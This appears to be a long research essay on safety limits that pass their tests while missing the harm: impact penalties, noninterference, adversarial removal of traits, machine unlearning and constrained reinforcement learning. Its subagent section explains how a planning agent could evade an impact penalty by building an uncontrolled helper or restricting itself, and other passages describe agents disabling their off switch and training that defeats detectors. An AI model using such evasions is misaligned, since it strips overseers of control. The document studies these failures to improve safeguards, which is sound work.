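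In Box, one of the gridworlds from Leike and colleagues, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways. The agent could later push it back, but would then be standing on the other side of the box. Neither push allows an exact return to the starting state, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both. Because of this flaw, called magnitude insensitivity, the agent takes the shortest route.

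| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails Box | Fails Sushi | Fails Sushi |
| Inaction | Fails Box, and fails Vase if discounted | Fails Vase, unless undiscounted and charging only for losses | Fails Vase, or gives mixed results if charging only for losses |
| Stepwise inaction | Fails Box | Passes all three | Passes all three |

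The failures in this table are stronger evidence than the passes. For each penalty in each gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, which the agent never saw. A penalty therefore failed only if none of the eight values worked, and passed if at least one did. An operator who sees only the vent reading could not choose β this way, because the choice depends on knowing the true performance.

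In a fourth gridworld, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost abilities disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising any change also discourages useful changes. Krakovna and colleagues did not test stepwise inaction in this gridworld, because their method of computing it assumed a world without chance events.

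### Effects that arrive late

A baseline that is only one step old misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty.

An inaction rollout corrects for this by running a model of the world forward twice with the agent idle, once from the state after its action and once from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first run and survives in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it lets go. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two runs at every future step *k*, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. If γ is 0.99, a lasting loss that first appears after 144 steps, which is one day at the tank, keeps 24 percent of the weight it would have if it appeared immediately. For the half-shut valve, a rollout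 would show pressure building and vapour escaping through the hatch, provided that the model includes a hatch.

Rollouts can also leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must leave a house to reach a store. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this as soon as the agent opens the door, and the agent receives a penalty. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The plain inaction baseline avoids this problem because it uses a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is intact.

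The 2020 paper therefore goes back to plain inaction, which brings back offsetting. Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting because the open door was only a means to the task, whereas putting the vase back on the belt is undesirable because saving it was the task. The proposed solution is to reward every state in which the vase is intact, rather than the moment of rescue, so that the agent loses reward if it breaks the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for other damage. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as unsolved, and I find their objections persuasive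 for any agent that runs continuously, as the tank program does.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a car crashes if the agent driving it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent penalised relative to that outcome would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem arises with a tank that needs constant adjustment to stay at a safe pressure. Lindner and colleagues add that a rollout with an idle agent gives a wrong assessment of any action that needs a follow-up, such as a jump that needs a landing.

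The 2020 paper's method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but counts only tasks that would have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, this never gives the agent a reason to interfere. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered 0.05 times per episode in Sushi with this filter and 0.64 times without it. In the hardest box-pushing level, the agent caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when there was no penalty. The exact version of the method ran out of memory on that level.

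### An agent that builds a helper

Stuart Armstrong later found a more general weakness. Relative reachability and attainable utility both track what the agent itself could do, but an agent may be able to act through something else. Armstrong (2020) gives the example of a robot on a grid in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The robot's task is to get a blue button pressed, by itself or by another robot. The penalty tracks how quickly the robot could press a red button if it tried. At eight steps away, that ability is γ⁸. The parts of a second robot, the subagent, lie beside the first.

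With stepwise inaction, the robot can proceed as follows.

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. A turn of assembly leaves it exactly as far from the red button as an idle turn would, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the main task. The fastest way to get the red button pressed is still for the robot to walk there itself, so its ability hasn't changed and it again pays nothing.
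3. It attaches the legs and starts the subagent. The two idle turns keep the subagent out of the robot's way, so the robot's ability is still what it would have been after waiting.
4. From then on, the robot does nothing. The actual state and the baseline are now identical by definition, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

Stepwise inaction is affected most because of the fourth step. Every variant of it assigns no penalty to an idle turn, which designers usually want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline partly because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

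Inaction rollouts help to some extent. If the simulated robot follows a policy other than idleness, the real robot can program the subagent to behave well only while it sees that policy. If the simulated robot is idle, as the real one is, the subagent can't tell the two situations apart. In that case, Armstrong treats the penalty as a plain inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does.

The plain inaction baseline leaves some limits in place. The comparison is now always with a robot that never moved, whose ability to press the red button is γ⁸. If the robot is penalised only for exceeding that, it has to stay at least eight squares from the red button and reach the blue one by a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns. A subagent can take the short corridor, right beside the red button, and arrive in nine. With γ = 0.95, the long walk is worth 0.24 points, while spending ten turns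 building a subagent and then sending it is worth 0.38.

But the subagent can't step on the red button. If its route crossed the button, the robot could get the button pressed simply by waiting, so the robot's measured ability would rise and it would be penalised. A penalty meant to stop the robot from gaining the power to press the button has become a ban on pressing it. The robot must also give up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed a shout of "go south", the robot could use it to press the red button, and the penalty would count that ability. An agent can therefore lower its safety penalty by releasing a machine that nobody controls.

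Penalties for losing abilities work better against subagents. If the robot gives its own legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalised. Armstrong concludes that subagents do much more damage to attainable utility, which was meant to limit power, than to relative reachability, which was meant to keep options open. Even so, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that a sufficiently powerful agent can do drastic things and still keep all its options. They add that an agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building anything. Penalising changes to a long list of facts about the world also works against subagents when the comparison is with inaction from the start, since a change in Dhaka's air pressure counts whoever caused it.

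A natural fix is to count the subagent's abilities as well as the robot's. That requires a definition of a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that a simple one exists. The robot could get the same result by rolling a boulder down the corridor, for example. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and much the same is true of a machine with a fixed program.

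The subagent is the clearest example of a broader claim, that an agent can evade the penalty "by adding restrictions to its own future actions", because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later. A robot that disables its own ability to turn while walking can pass beside the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button. At the tank, a program might be penalised for its ability to release vapour. It could reduce that ability by putting a valve on a timer that it can't override, and the timer could then open the valve every night.

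These arguments rest on constructed examples, and a real penalty would involve many auxiliary goals, each of which the subagent would have to leave undisturbed. Armstrong replies that the penalty only has to be lower than for other ways of doing the job, not zero, and a clever subagent could satisfy many conditions at once. The argument applies mainly to systems that plan, because a system that learns by trial and error would have to arrive at a precisely programmed subagent by chance.

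### Penalising progress on the agent's own goal

The subagent trick works because the auxiliary goals are proxies for power, and an agent can become far better at its main goal while its ability at the auxiliary ones stays level. One reply is to drop the auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. Let *V*(*s*) be the most main reward that the agent could still earn from state *s*, and let *Q*(*s*, idle) be the most it could earn if it idled for one step first. The penalty for an action is then

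λ · max(E[V after the action] − E[V after idling], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, idle)),

where λ is again the weight. The reward for the present step doesn't count, so the agent can do its job without paying for it. Dividing by the cost of one idle step keeps the penalty from fading when the agent is already so capable that further gains look small.

This defeats the simplest subagents. *V* is the best that any course of action can achieve, and one such course is to sit idle while a subagent works, so a subagent can't deliver a large reward without raising *V*. The change also helped in a small gridworld with an off switch. The agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less under the older penalty, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the new one.

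The repair still leaves two gaps. An idle step still incurs no penalty, so once a subagent is running, the agent can avoid all further penalties by staying idle. And building the subagent need not raise *V*, because *V* is already high when the parts are within reach. The only thing left to penalise is the pace of the work, since a turn of building brings the reward one turn closer than an idle turn does. The agent can avoid this penalty too, by programming the subagent to waste a turn if it is finished on schedule and to start at once if it is finished a turn late. The reward then arrives at the same time either way, so the penalty is zero. The reply therefore removes the mismatch between auxiliary and main goals, but Armstrong's claim about agents that restrict themselves still stands.

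### Tests in a larger world

Most of this work used gridworlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules about neighbouring cells make patterns grow, die or move. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, but the reward ignores the fragile green patterns that are often nearby. The test scores side effects by how far green cells would have to move to turn the actual outcome into the one that would have occurred without the agent. Because the world can be chaotic, the test averages a thousand states for each outcome.

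Wainwright and Eckersley intend this score as a held-out measure, because an agent trained on it could learn to spare green cells without learning to avoid damage in general.

Attainable utility had already done well in small gridworlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls it surprising that even randomly generated auxiliary goals, which contain no information about what the designer wants, made agents cautious and effective. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, which has billions of states, using a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

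| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns in a static world | Higher | 28 percent |
| The same, with more green patterns | Lower | 63 percent |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 111 percent | 39 percent |
| Remove patterns in a static world | About equal | About 75 percent |

These reductions are real but uneven, and they did not require telling the agent anything about green cells. When the task was to remove patterns, a much cruder penalty, which penalises the agent for every cell that differs from the start, caused fewer side effects than attainable utility but earned less reward. When cells grew at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward and wandered about, as one would expect when a penalty compares a world that changes by itself with its starting state.

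Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary goal was enough because wrecking a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once. They could not explain why four or eight goals worked less well than one. The penalty's weight also mattered a great deal, and when they raised it far enough, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, they evaluated agents on the levels used for training. When they trained on more levels, side effects tended to rise, but even the worst version of the penalty did better than no penalty.

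SafeLife measures the damage an agent does through carelessness. An agent that tramples green cells gains nothing from the damage itself, so a small penalty can be enough to prevent it. The tank program, however, gains throughput from the leak, and Armstrong's robot gains a shorter route by evading the penalty. Good results in SafeLife are therefore weak evidence that a penalty would work in either case.

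### Toxic waste and the agent's own model

A penalty on the amount of change does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces a little toxic waste, so the penalty favours the toxic one. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one allows it to poison people. The plant needs a measure that accounts for which chemicals are dangerous, which means the designer has to write the list that the penalty was meant to replace.

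Lindner and colleagues also expect side-effect penalties to work poorly in chaotic environments, where even moving about can change the weather. If every action has large consequences, the penalty is either so strong that the agent does nothing or too weak to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of the consequences of each action. Designers usually set the penalty's weight by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the range of useful weights may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go directly from an idle agent to a harmful one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead describes a method that adjusts the weight while the agent is operating.

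Naiff and Goel are more concerned that an agent outside a simulator has to estimate both the baseline and its own impact with its own model of the world. It can therefore lower its penalty by changing the model to predict little impact, while its real impact stays the same. Even if the agent changes the model only to make it more accurate, the penalty can go wrong, because a concept of impact that matched human judgement in a crude model may stop matching it in a better one. They found little research on either problem.

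They do see one advantage in penalising side effects over teaching an AI everything people value. People who disagree about whether an event is good may still agree that it is big. Where they disagree about its size too, the designer can use the highest estimate, because an overestimate reduces performance somewhat but does no harm.

Later work has not removed the main obstacles. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds that impact measures still apply mainly to simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world, and nobody can fully observe the environments where advanced agents work. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, and proposes that harm to the people affected should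 come first. Both points apply to the tank, where a penalty computed from what the program observes would be zero for a worker poisoned in the yard, as long as every valve still worked.

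## Leak tests passed while the information remains

A hospital that trains a language model on patient records may require that no record get out, and it can define this in two ways. Under a test-based definition, the model passes if a detector the hospital chooses, such as a list of questions about each patient, finds nothing. Under an effect-based definition, the model passes if everything an outsider can observe would be the same without the record. The effect-based definition is far harder to check, but it covers any question someone might think of, not only those on the hospital's list.

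### Confinement and noninterference

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, which is a program owned by someone else. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't leak the data to its owner, and preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. If the service does its job badly, the customer can show the wrong outputs as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

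Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and anything else that the service can write and its owner can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill, whose amount can carry a few bits of data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a service that alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can observe the pattern. The effect may be small and noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect isn't zero. To confine a program, the system would have to block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

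Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, replaced the list of channels with a comparison, which they called noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states it as follows. Let α be any sequence of actions by the users of a machine, and let purge(α, v) be the same sequence without the actions of anyone who must not influence user *v*. The machine is secure if, for every α and every action *a* that *v* takes next,

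output after α, a = output after purge(α, v), a.

Suppose Alice must not influence Bob, but they share a disk. Alice fills it, and when Bob tries to save a file, the machine reports that the disk is full. Bob has read none of Alice's files, so a rule about who may read what still holds. But the machine would have saved Bob's file if Alice had not filled the disk, so she can signal to him by filling and emptying it. Rushby writes that rules about access are easy to interpret in ways that satisfy "the letter, but not the intent".

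The message about the full disk is harmless in itself, and leaks information only because it wouldn't have appeared without Alice. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* argues more generally that outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture this kind of security. A log of one run can show that a program opened a forbidden file, but showing that information leaked requires a comparison with a run in which the secret was absent.

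Nobody can try every sequence of actions, but the unwinding theorem reduces the problem to checking single steps. Noninterference holds for sequences of any length if three conditions are met: states that look alike to Bob give him the same outputs, any action taken in two such states leads to states that still look alike to him, and Alice's actions never change how a state looks to him. Checking these conditions doesn't require a list of channels.

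The proof covers only the outputs in the mathematical description of the machine. If the description leaves out response times, the proof does not cover leaks through delays. Strict noninterference also rules out some useful systems. Rushby gives the example of an encryption controller, which has to let private messages influence what goes out on a public network, but only through the encryption device and a bypass for addresses. The amended policy can confine the flow to those two routes, but it does not specify what the encryption device and the bypass must do.

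### An encoder that beat its own adversary

Developers rarely have such a proof for a neural network, so they rely on tests. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed early and clearly how a test can fail when training uses it as a target.

An encoder turned each Twitter message into a list of numbers, and a classifier used the numbers to judge whether the message was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The numbers were supposed to reveal nothing about the author's race, gender or age. Each trait had two values, equally common in the data, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and dialect, which made race unusually easy to read from the text.

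Elazar and Goldberg call a trait guarded if nobody can train a classifier that predicts it from the encodings better than chance. To get there, they used adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, learns to guess the trait from the encoding, while training adjusts the encoder to minimise

task error − λ × adversary's error,

where λ sets how much hiding the trait matters. In every setting, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which looked like complete success. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, the attacker, on its encodings. It had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same messages.

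| Task and trait | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed much of the information about race but hardly any about gender. On 166,000 new messages, the attacker did even better, correctly guessing race from the sentiment encodings 59.7 percent of the time. Overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but fails on others, can't explain the result, because attackers also scored 58.1 to 64.3 percent on the adversary's own training messages.

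An adversary can fail while the information stays in the encoding. Suppose one number in the encoding is positive for authors over 35 and negative for younger ones. The adversary learns to read the sign, and training can defeat it by swapping the signs, which removes no information. The adversary learns the new rule, training swaps the signs back, and over time the adversary does no better than chance. Once the encoder stops changing, a new classifier can read everyone's age group. A real encoding has many more numbers and can shift in subtler ways. Training adjusts the encoder only against the current adversary, so it favours any change that defeats that adversary, whether or not the trait becomes harder to read. The same risk arises when developers penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

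Elazar and Goldberg also suspected that rare words contribute to the leak, because a word that strongly marks one group but seldom appears gets few adjustments in training. Messages that the attackers classified consistently did contain rarer words than those on which they split evenly.

Elazar and Goldberg tried a larger adversary, a larger adversarial weight λ, and several adversaries at once. Each change helped in some settings but not in all. For race in the sentiment task, five adversaries cut the attacker's accuracy from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but two raised it to 57.4, and tripling λ raised it to 60.2. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn its main task. When the data linked race to sentiment, as real data often would, the attacker reached 60.6 percent with the standard adversary and 58.6 with five. Larger adversaries made this leak worse, raising accuracy to as much as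 69.4 percent. The lowest accuracy in any setting was 53.2 percent, for age. The adversary's score during training therefore can't show whether the encoder has removed the information, and Elazar and Goldberg recommend using a separately trained attacker as a held-out measure.

### Models that forget only at the output

Machine unlearning tries to remove certain data or knowledge from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Its standard is based on effects, much like the purge that Goguen and Meseguer apply to actions. The unlearned model should behave like a new model trained without the unwanted data. Because retraining is expensive, developers often rely on a substitute test, such as the unlearned model's accuracy on the data it should have forgotten.

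*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond that test by examining the internal layers of image classifiers that had to forget whole classes, such as aeroplanes. It compares each network's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the output of the network's last internal layer while the network itself stays frozen. The probe's training data included the forgotten classes. This table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes in two of the six settings, one with a single class removed from the ten in the CIFAR-10 image set and the other with 20 removed from the larger Tiny-ImageNet.

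| Network | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | Tiny-ImageNet, output | Tiny-ImageNet, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Trained on random labels for the forgotten images | 0.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 57.8% |
| Trained to differ from the original on them (SCRUB) | 0.0% | 74.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Trained to raise its error on them (NegGrad+) | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
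| Retrained without them | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 30.4% |

The outputs suggest almost complete forgetting, but the probe recovers much of the original accuracy. A probe can succeed even when nothing remains from the deleted images, because a network that has never seen an aeroplane still learns shapes and textures that help to identify one. The probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of a leak only where it exceeds that of the retrained network in the last row. On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes removed, every unlearning method exceeded this baseline by at least 24 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, some methods scored above it and others below. On CIFAR-100 with one of the 100 classes removed, all of them scored below it. The evidence of leftover information is much stronger for large removals than for small ones.

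Gao and colleagues also found how unlearning makes the outputs look as if a class has been forgotten. The network's final layer has a set of weights for each class, which normally points in the same direction as the average internal features of that class. Unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from its features but left the features clustered as before. When the researchers let each of the seven methods change only the final layer, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0.01 percent or less, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93 percent. These networks therefore passed the usual test even though their internal features were exactly the original ones.

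Their remedy ties each class's final weights to its average features, so training can't change one without changing the other. With one unlearning method, UNSIR, this cut the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85.3 to 31.2 percent. The network's output accuracy on that class rose from 0.5 to 12.9 percent, so a developer who checked only the outputs would have rejected the improvement. The probe's accuracy also fell far below the 77.4 percent it reached on a network retrained without the class. The remedy therefore made the class harder to recover than if the network had never been trained on it, which the effect-based standard doesn't require. When the unlearning method used random labels instead, the remedy did little, and the probe still reached 85.7 percent.

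Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, directly compared networks with a retrained one on a larger scale. They removed 100 random classes from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training images. DUCK, the best method by output scores, got 0.9 percent of images from the forgotten classes right and 74.6 percent of the others, close to the retrained network's 0 and 76.0. They then measured how similarly two networks represent the same images, on a scale where 100 means identical. On pictures of household and office objects, DUCK's network scored 90.7 for similarity to the retrained network, only slightly above the 89.8 scored by the original network, which had forgotten nothing.

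All the methods left the network closer to the original than to the retrained one, or far from both. Three of them badly damaged it, including one that raises the error on the images to be forgotten and reduced accuracy on the classes the network should have kept to 11.4 percent. Removing classes at random is a lenient test, because similar classes usually remain and support the same features. When Kim and colleagues instead removed classes that resembled the test images, and increased the number removed from 100 to 300, the output scores of the two best methods stayed high while their internal similarity to the retrained network fell.

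Kim and colleagues attribute this to a "path of least resistance". Training has to satisfy a score computed from the outputs, and adjusting the last layer is much easier than reorganising the layers beneath it. They warn that future methods might overfit to their own benchmark too. If developers train against a linear probe or a similarity score, that detector will have the same role as the adversary in the Twitter experiment, and someone will need a new detector.

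### Testing the tests

If a metric can show forgetting that hasn't happened, developers need a way to choose between metrics. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) proposed two tests of such metrics for language models and applied them to 12 metrics. The researchers used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and facts about fictitious authors, so they knew which models had seen the facts.

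Faithfulness measures how well a metric distinguishes models that have the knowledge from models that don't. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models of each kind in varied ways. A metric's faithfulness score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen one without it. The score is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

Robustness measures whether a clean result survives two changes to the model. The first is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. This adds no knowledge, so the metric's reading shouldn't rise. The second is relearning, in which the researchers retrain the unlearned model on the forgotten facts and train a model that never had them on the same facts. If the reading rises by 0.4 for the unlearned model and 0.2 for the other, the metric scores 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The score is reduced because the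 unlearned model's faster gain suggests that the earlier clean reading missed something. Scores are capped at 1. The researchers ran these checks on models from a pool of about 400, excluding any that had lost more than a fifth of their general usefulness or that the metric had not rated as unlearned.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests with 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low.

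| Model type and metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Text: Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Text: best membership-inference metric | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Text: ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Images and text: BLEU | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Images and text: Truth Ratio | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Images and text: KS-Test | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
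| Images and text: fill in the blank | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Extraction Strength, the best metric for text, measures how little of a passage a model needs before it can complete the rest exactly. Truth Ratio compares the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers. Membership-inference metrics estimate whether an item was in the training data, often from how confidently the model predicts it. ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one, and KS-Test compares a model's Truth Ratios with those of a model that was never trained on the data.

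Neither ranking carries over to the other setting. Truth Ratio was the most faithful metric for text but among the less robust, while for images and text it was the most robust but only moderately faithful. Robustness alone also means little, since a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust, as Dorna and colleagues point out. The fill-in-the-blank test comes close to giving the same number every time.

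The same caution applies to unlearning methods. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the method with the best robustness score had reduced the model's general usefulness from 0.421 to 0.066, so the facts may have been hard to recover mostly because the model was broken. Among the text methods, GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting, while a model that had never seen the facts scored 0.31. GradDiff's privacy score was 0.003 because it behaved so differently from that model. A developer would therefore do better to stop once the model behaves as if it had never seen the data than to push the forgetting score as high as possible.

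These studies test metrics on models produced by existing unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues expect that testers will need models designed to challenge the metrics as the metrics improve. For now, a high score is good evidence that a metric works on models that were not designed to defeat it.

### A guarantee against a limited adversary

Many operators don't need protection from every possible outsider. If a company runs an image classifier on its own computers and returns only a label, users never see the internal features, and an unlearning method that changes only the last layer may be adequate. A probe that finds a leak in those features has found one that only people with access to them could exploit. If the company publishes the network, everyone has that access.

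Lampson allowed for a compromise of this sort. Blocking covert channels completely could be expensive, so a customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for a limit on how much information they carry. The Twitter results show what such a limit might look like. An attacker who guesses a balanced two-way trait with 56 percent accuracy has gained at least

1 + 0.56 log₂ 0.56 + 0.44 log₂ 0.44 ≈ 0.01 bits

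from each message, where one bit would settle the question. For a single message, that may be tolerable. But if the attacker has 101 messages by the same author, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 89 percent of the time. Errors on one person's messages probably aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, a guarantee has to state how many observations the adversary gets as well as what kind.

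A leak test also needs a detector that is at least as capable as the adversary and was not used in training. The Twitter adversary met neither requirement, because it was part of training and a fresh classifier of the same design did better on the same data.

How far this defence applies depends on what the model is supposed to forget. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a deletion request names particular data. Even for privacy, the law treats data as either deleted or not, while the available checks give only probabilities. Dangerous abilities are harder to remove, because a model may rebuild them from harmless knowledge worth keeping. Developers may not know in advance what to test for, and Barez and colleagues expect them to revise the target repeatedly as new forms of the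 ability appear, much as designers revise a reward after an agent exploits it.

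## Limits that hold on average or only during tests

A limit can target the right harm and still allow much of it, because of how the measurements are combined or when they are taken. Many limits on trained agents apply to an average over many runs, so a few runs can be disastrous while the average stays within the limit. Others apply only under test conditions, and a system may behave differently the rest of the time.

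### Two policies with the same average

Most research on training agents within limits uses a model called the constrained Markov decision process. The agent acts in episodes, such as days at the tank. Each episode τ has a total reward *R*(τ) and a total cost *C*(τ), and training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[*R*(τ)] subject to E[*C*(τ)] ≤ *d*,

where E is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce and *d* is the budget.

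Suppose the budget *d* is 25. A steady policy has a cost of 20 in every episode. An erratic policy has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 2,000 in the hundredth. Both average 20, so both meet the budget, and training picks whichever earns more reward. Many training methods enforce the budget by maximising E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*) and raising the weight λ while the average cost exceeds *d*. The penalty is identical for the two policies, so no value of λ changes which one training prefers. *SteinGate* (2026) describes this as balancing rare, catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs.

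Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ *q*(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 1 − α to 1,

where *q*(*u*) is the cost that a share *u* of episodes do not exceed. With α at 5 percent, the steady policy scores 20. For the erratic policy, the worst five episodes in a hundred are one that costs 2,000 and four that cost nothing, so it scores 400.

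| Limit | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| At most 5 percent of episodes above 25 | 0 percent, passes | 1 percent, passes |
| Mean of the worst 5 percent at most 25 | 20, passes | 400, fails |
| No episode above 25 | Passes | Fails |

The second limit allows the disaster because it restricts how often an episode exceeds 25, but not by how much. CVaR is still an average, so a limit on it can also allow a disaster that is rare enough. If the erratic policy's 2,000 occurred once in 2,000 episodes, its CVaR would be 20. Even if each episode had a one in a hundred chance of disaster, there would be a 37 percent chance that a hundred test episodes included none, and the measured average and CVaR would then both be zero.

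Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far trained agents exceed their cost budgets in their worst episodes. They ran five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards, with a budget of 25 per episode. Costs in the worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, however, the overall average also exceeded the budget, so checking it would have revealed the breach. The ninth is the clearest real counterpart of the erratic policy. Its cost averaged 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms.

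They then tried to control the worst episodes with four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs. Some penalised CVaR directly, and others included the remaining budget in the agent's input. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In tasks where a simulated animal or robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods did keep the worst episodes within budget at a good return. One of these was an ordinary algorithm given a lower budget than the real one.

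Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a limit on the worst episodes works when an agent can often produce episodes that are both safe and productive, which is possible in the running tasks but hardly possible in the crowded navigation tasks. In one set of runs on a navigation task, as the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, the return stayed near 27 but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The explanation is plausible, but they managed to control the cost only in running tasks, so some other difference between running and navigation tasks could account for the result.

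### Limits on every episode and every step

Stricter limits do away with the average. In a survey of the field, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common forms. One requires every episode to stay within budget, with probability 1. Another applies to each step *t*:

P[*c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1 for every *t*,

where ξ is the most that any single step may cost. At the tank, dividing the daily ten kilograms evenly over 144 readings gives a ξ of 69 grams. That would rule out the nine-kilogram burst which poisons a worker and leaves the day under its limit. The wording matters, because a third form limits only the *expected* cost of each step. If the erratic policy's 2,000 always falls at the same step, the expected cost of that step is 20, and a limit of 25 on every step lets it through.

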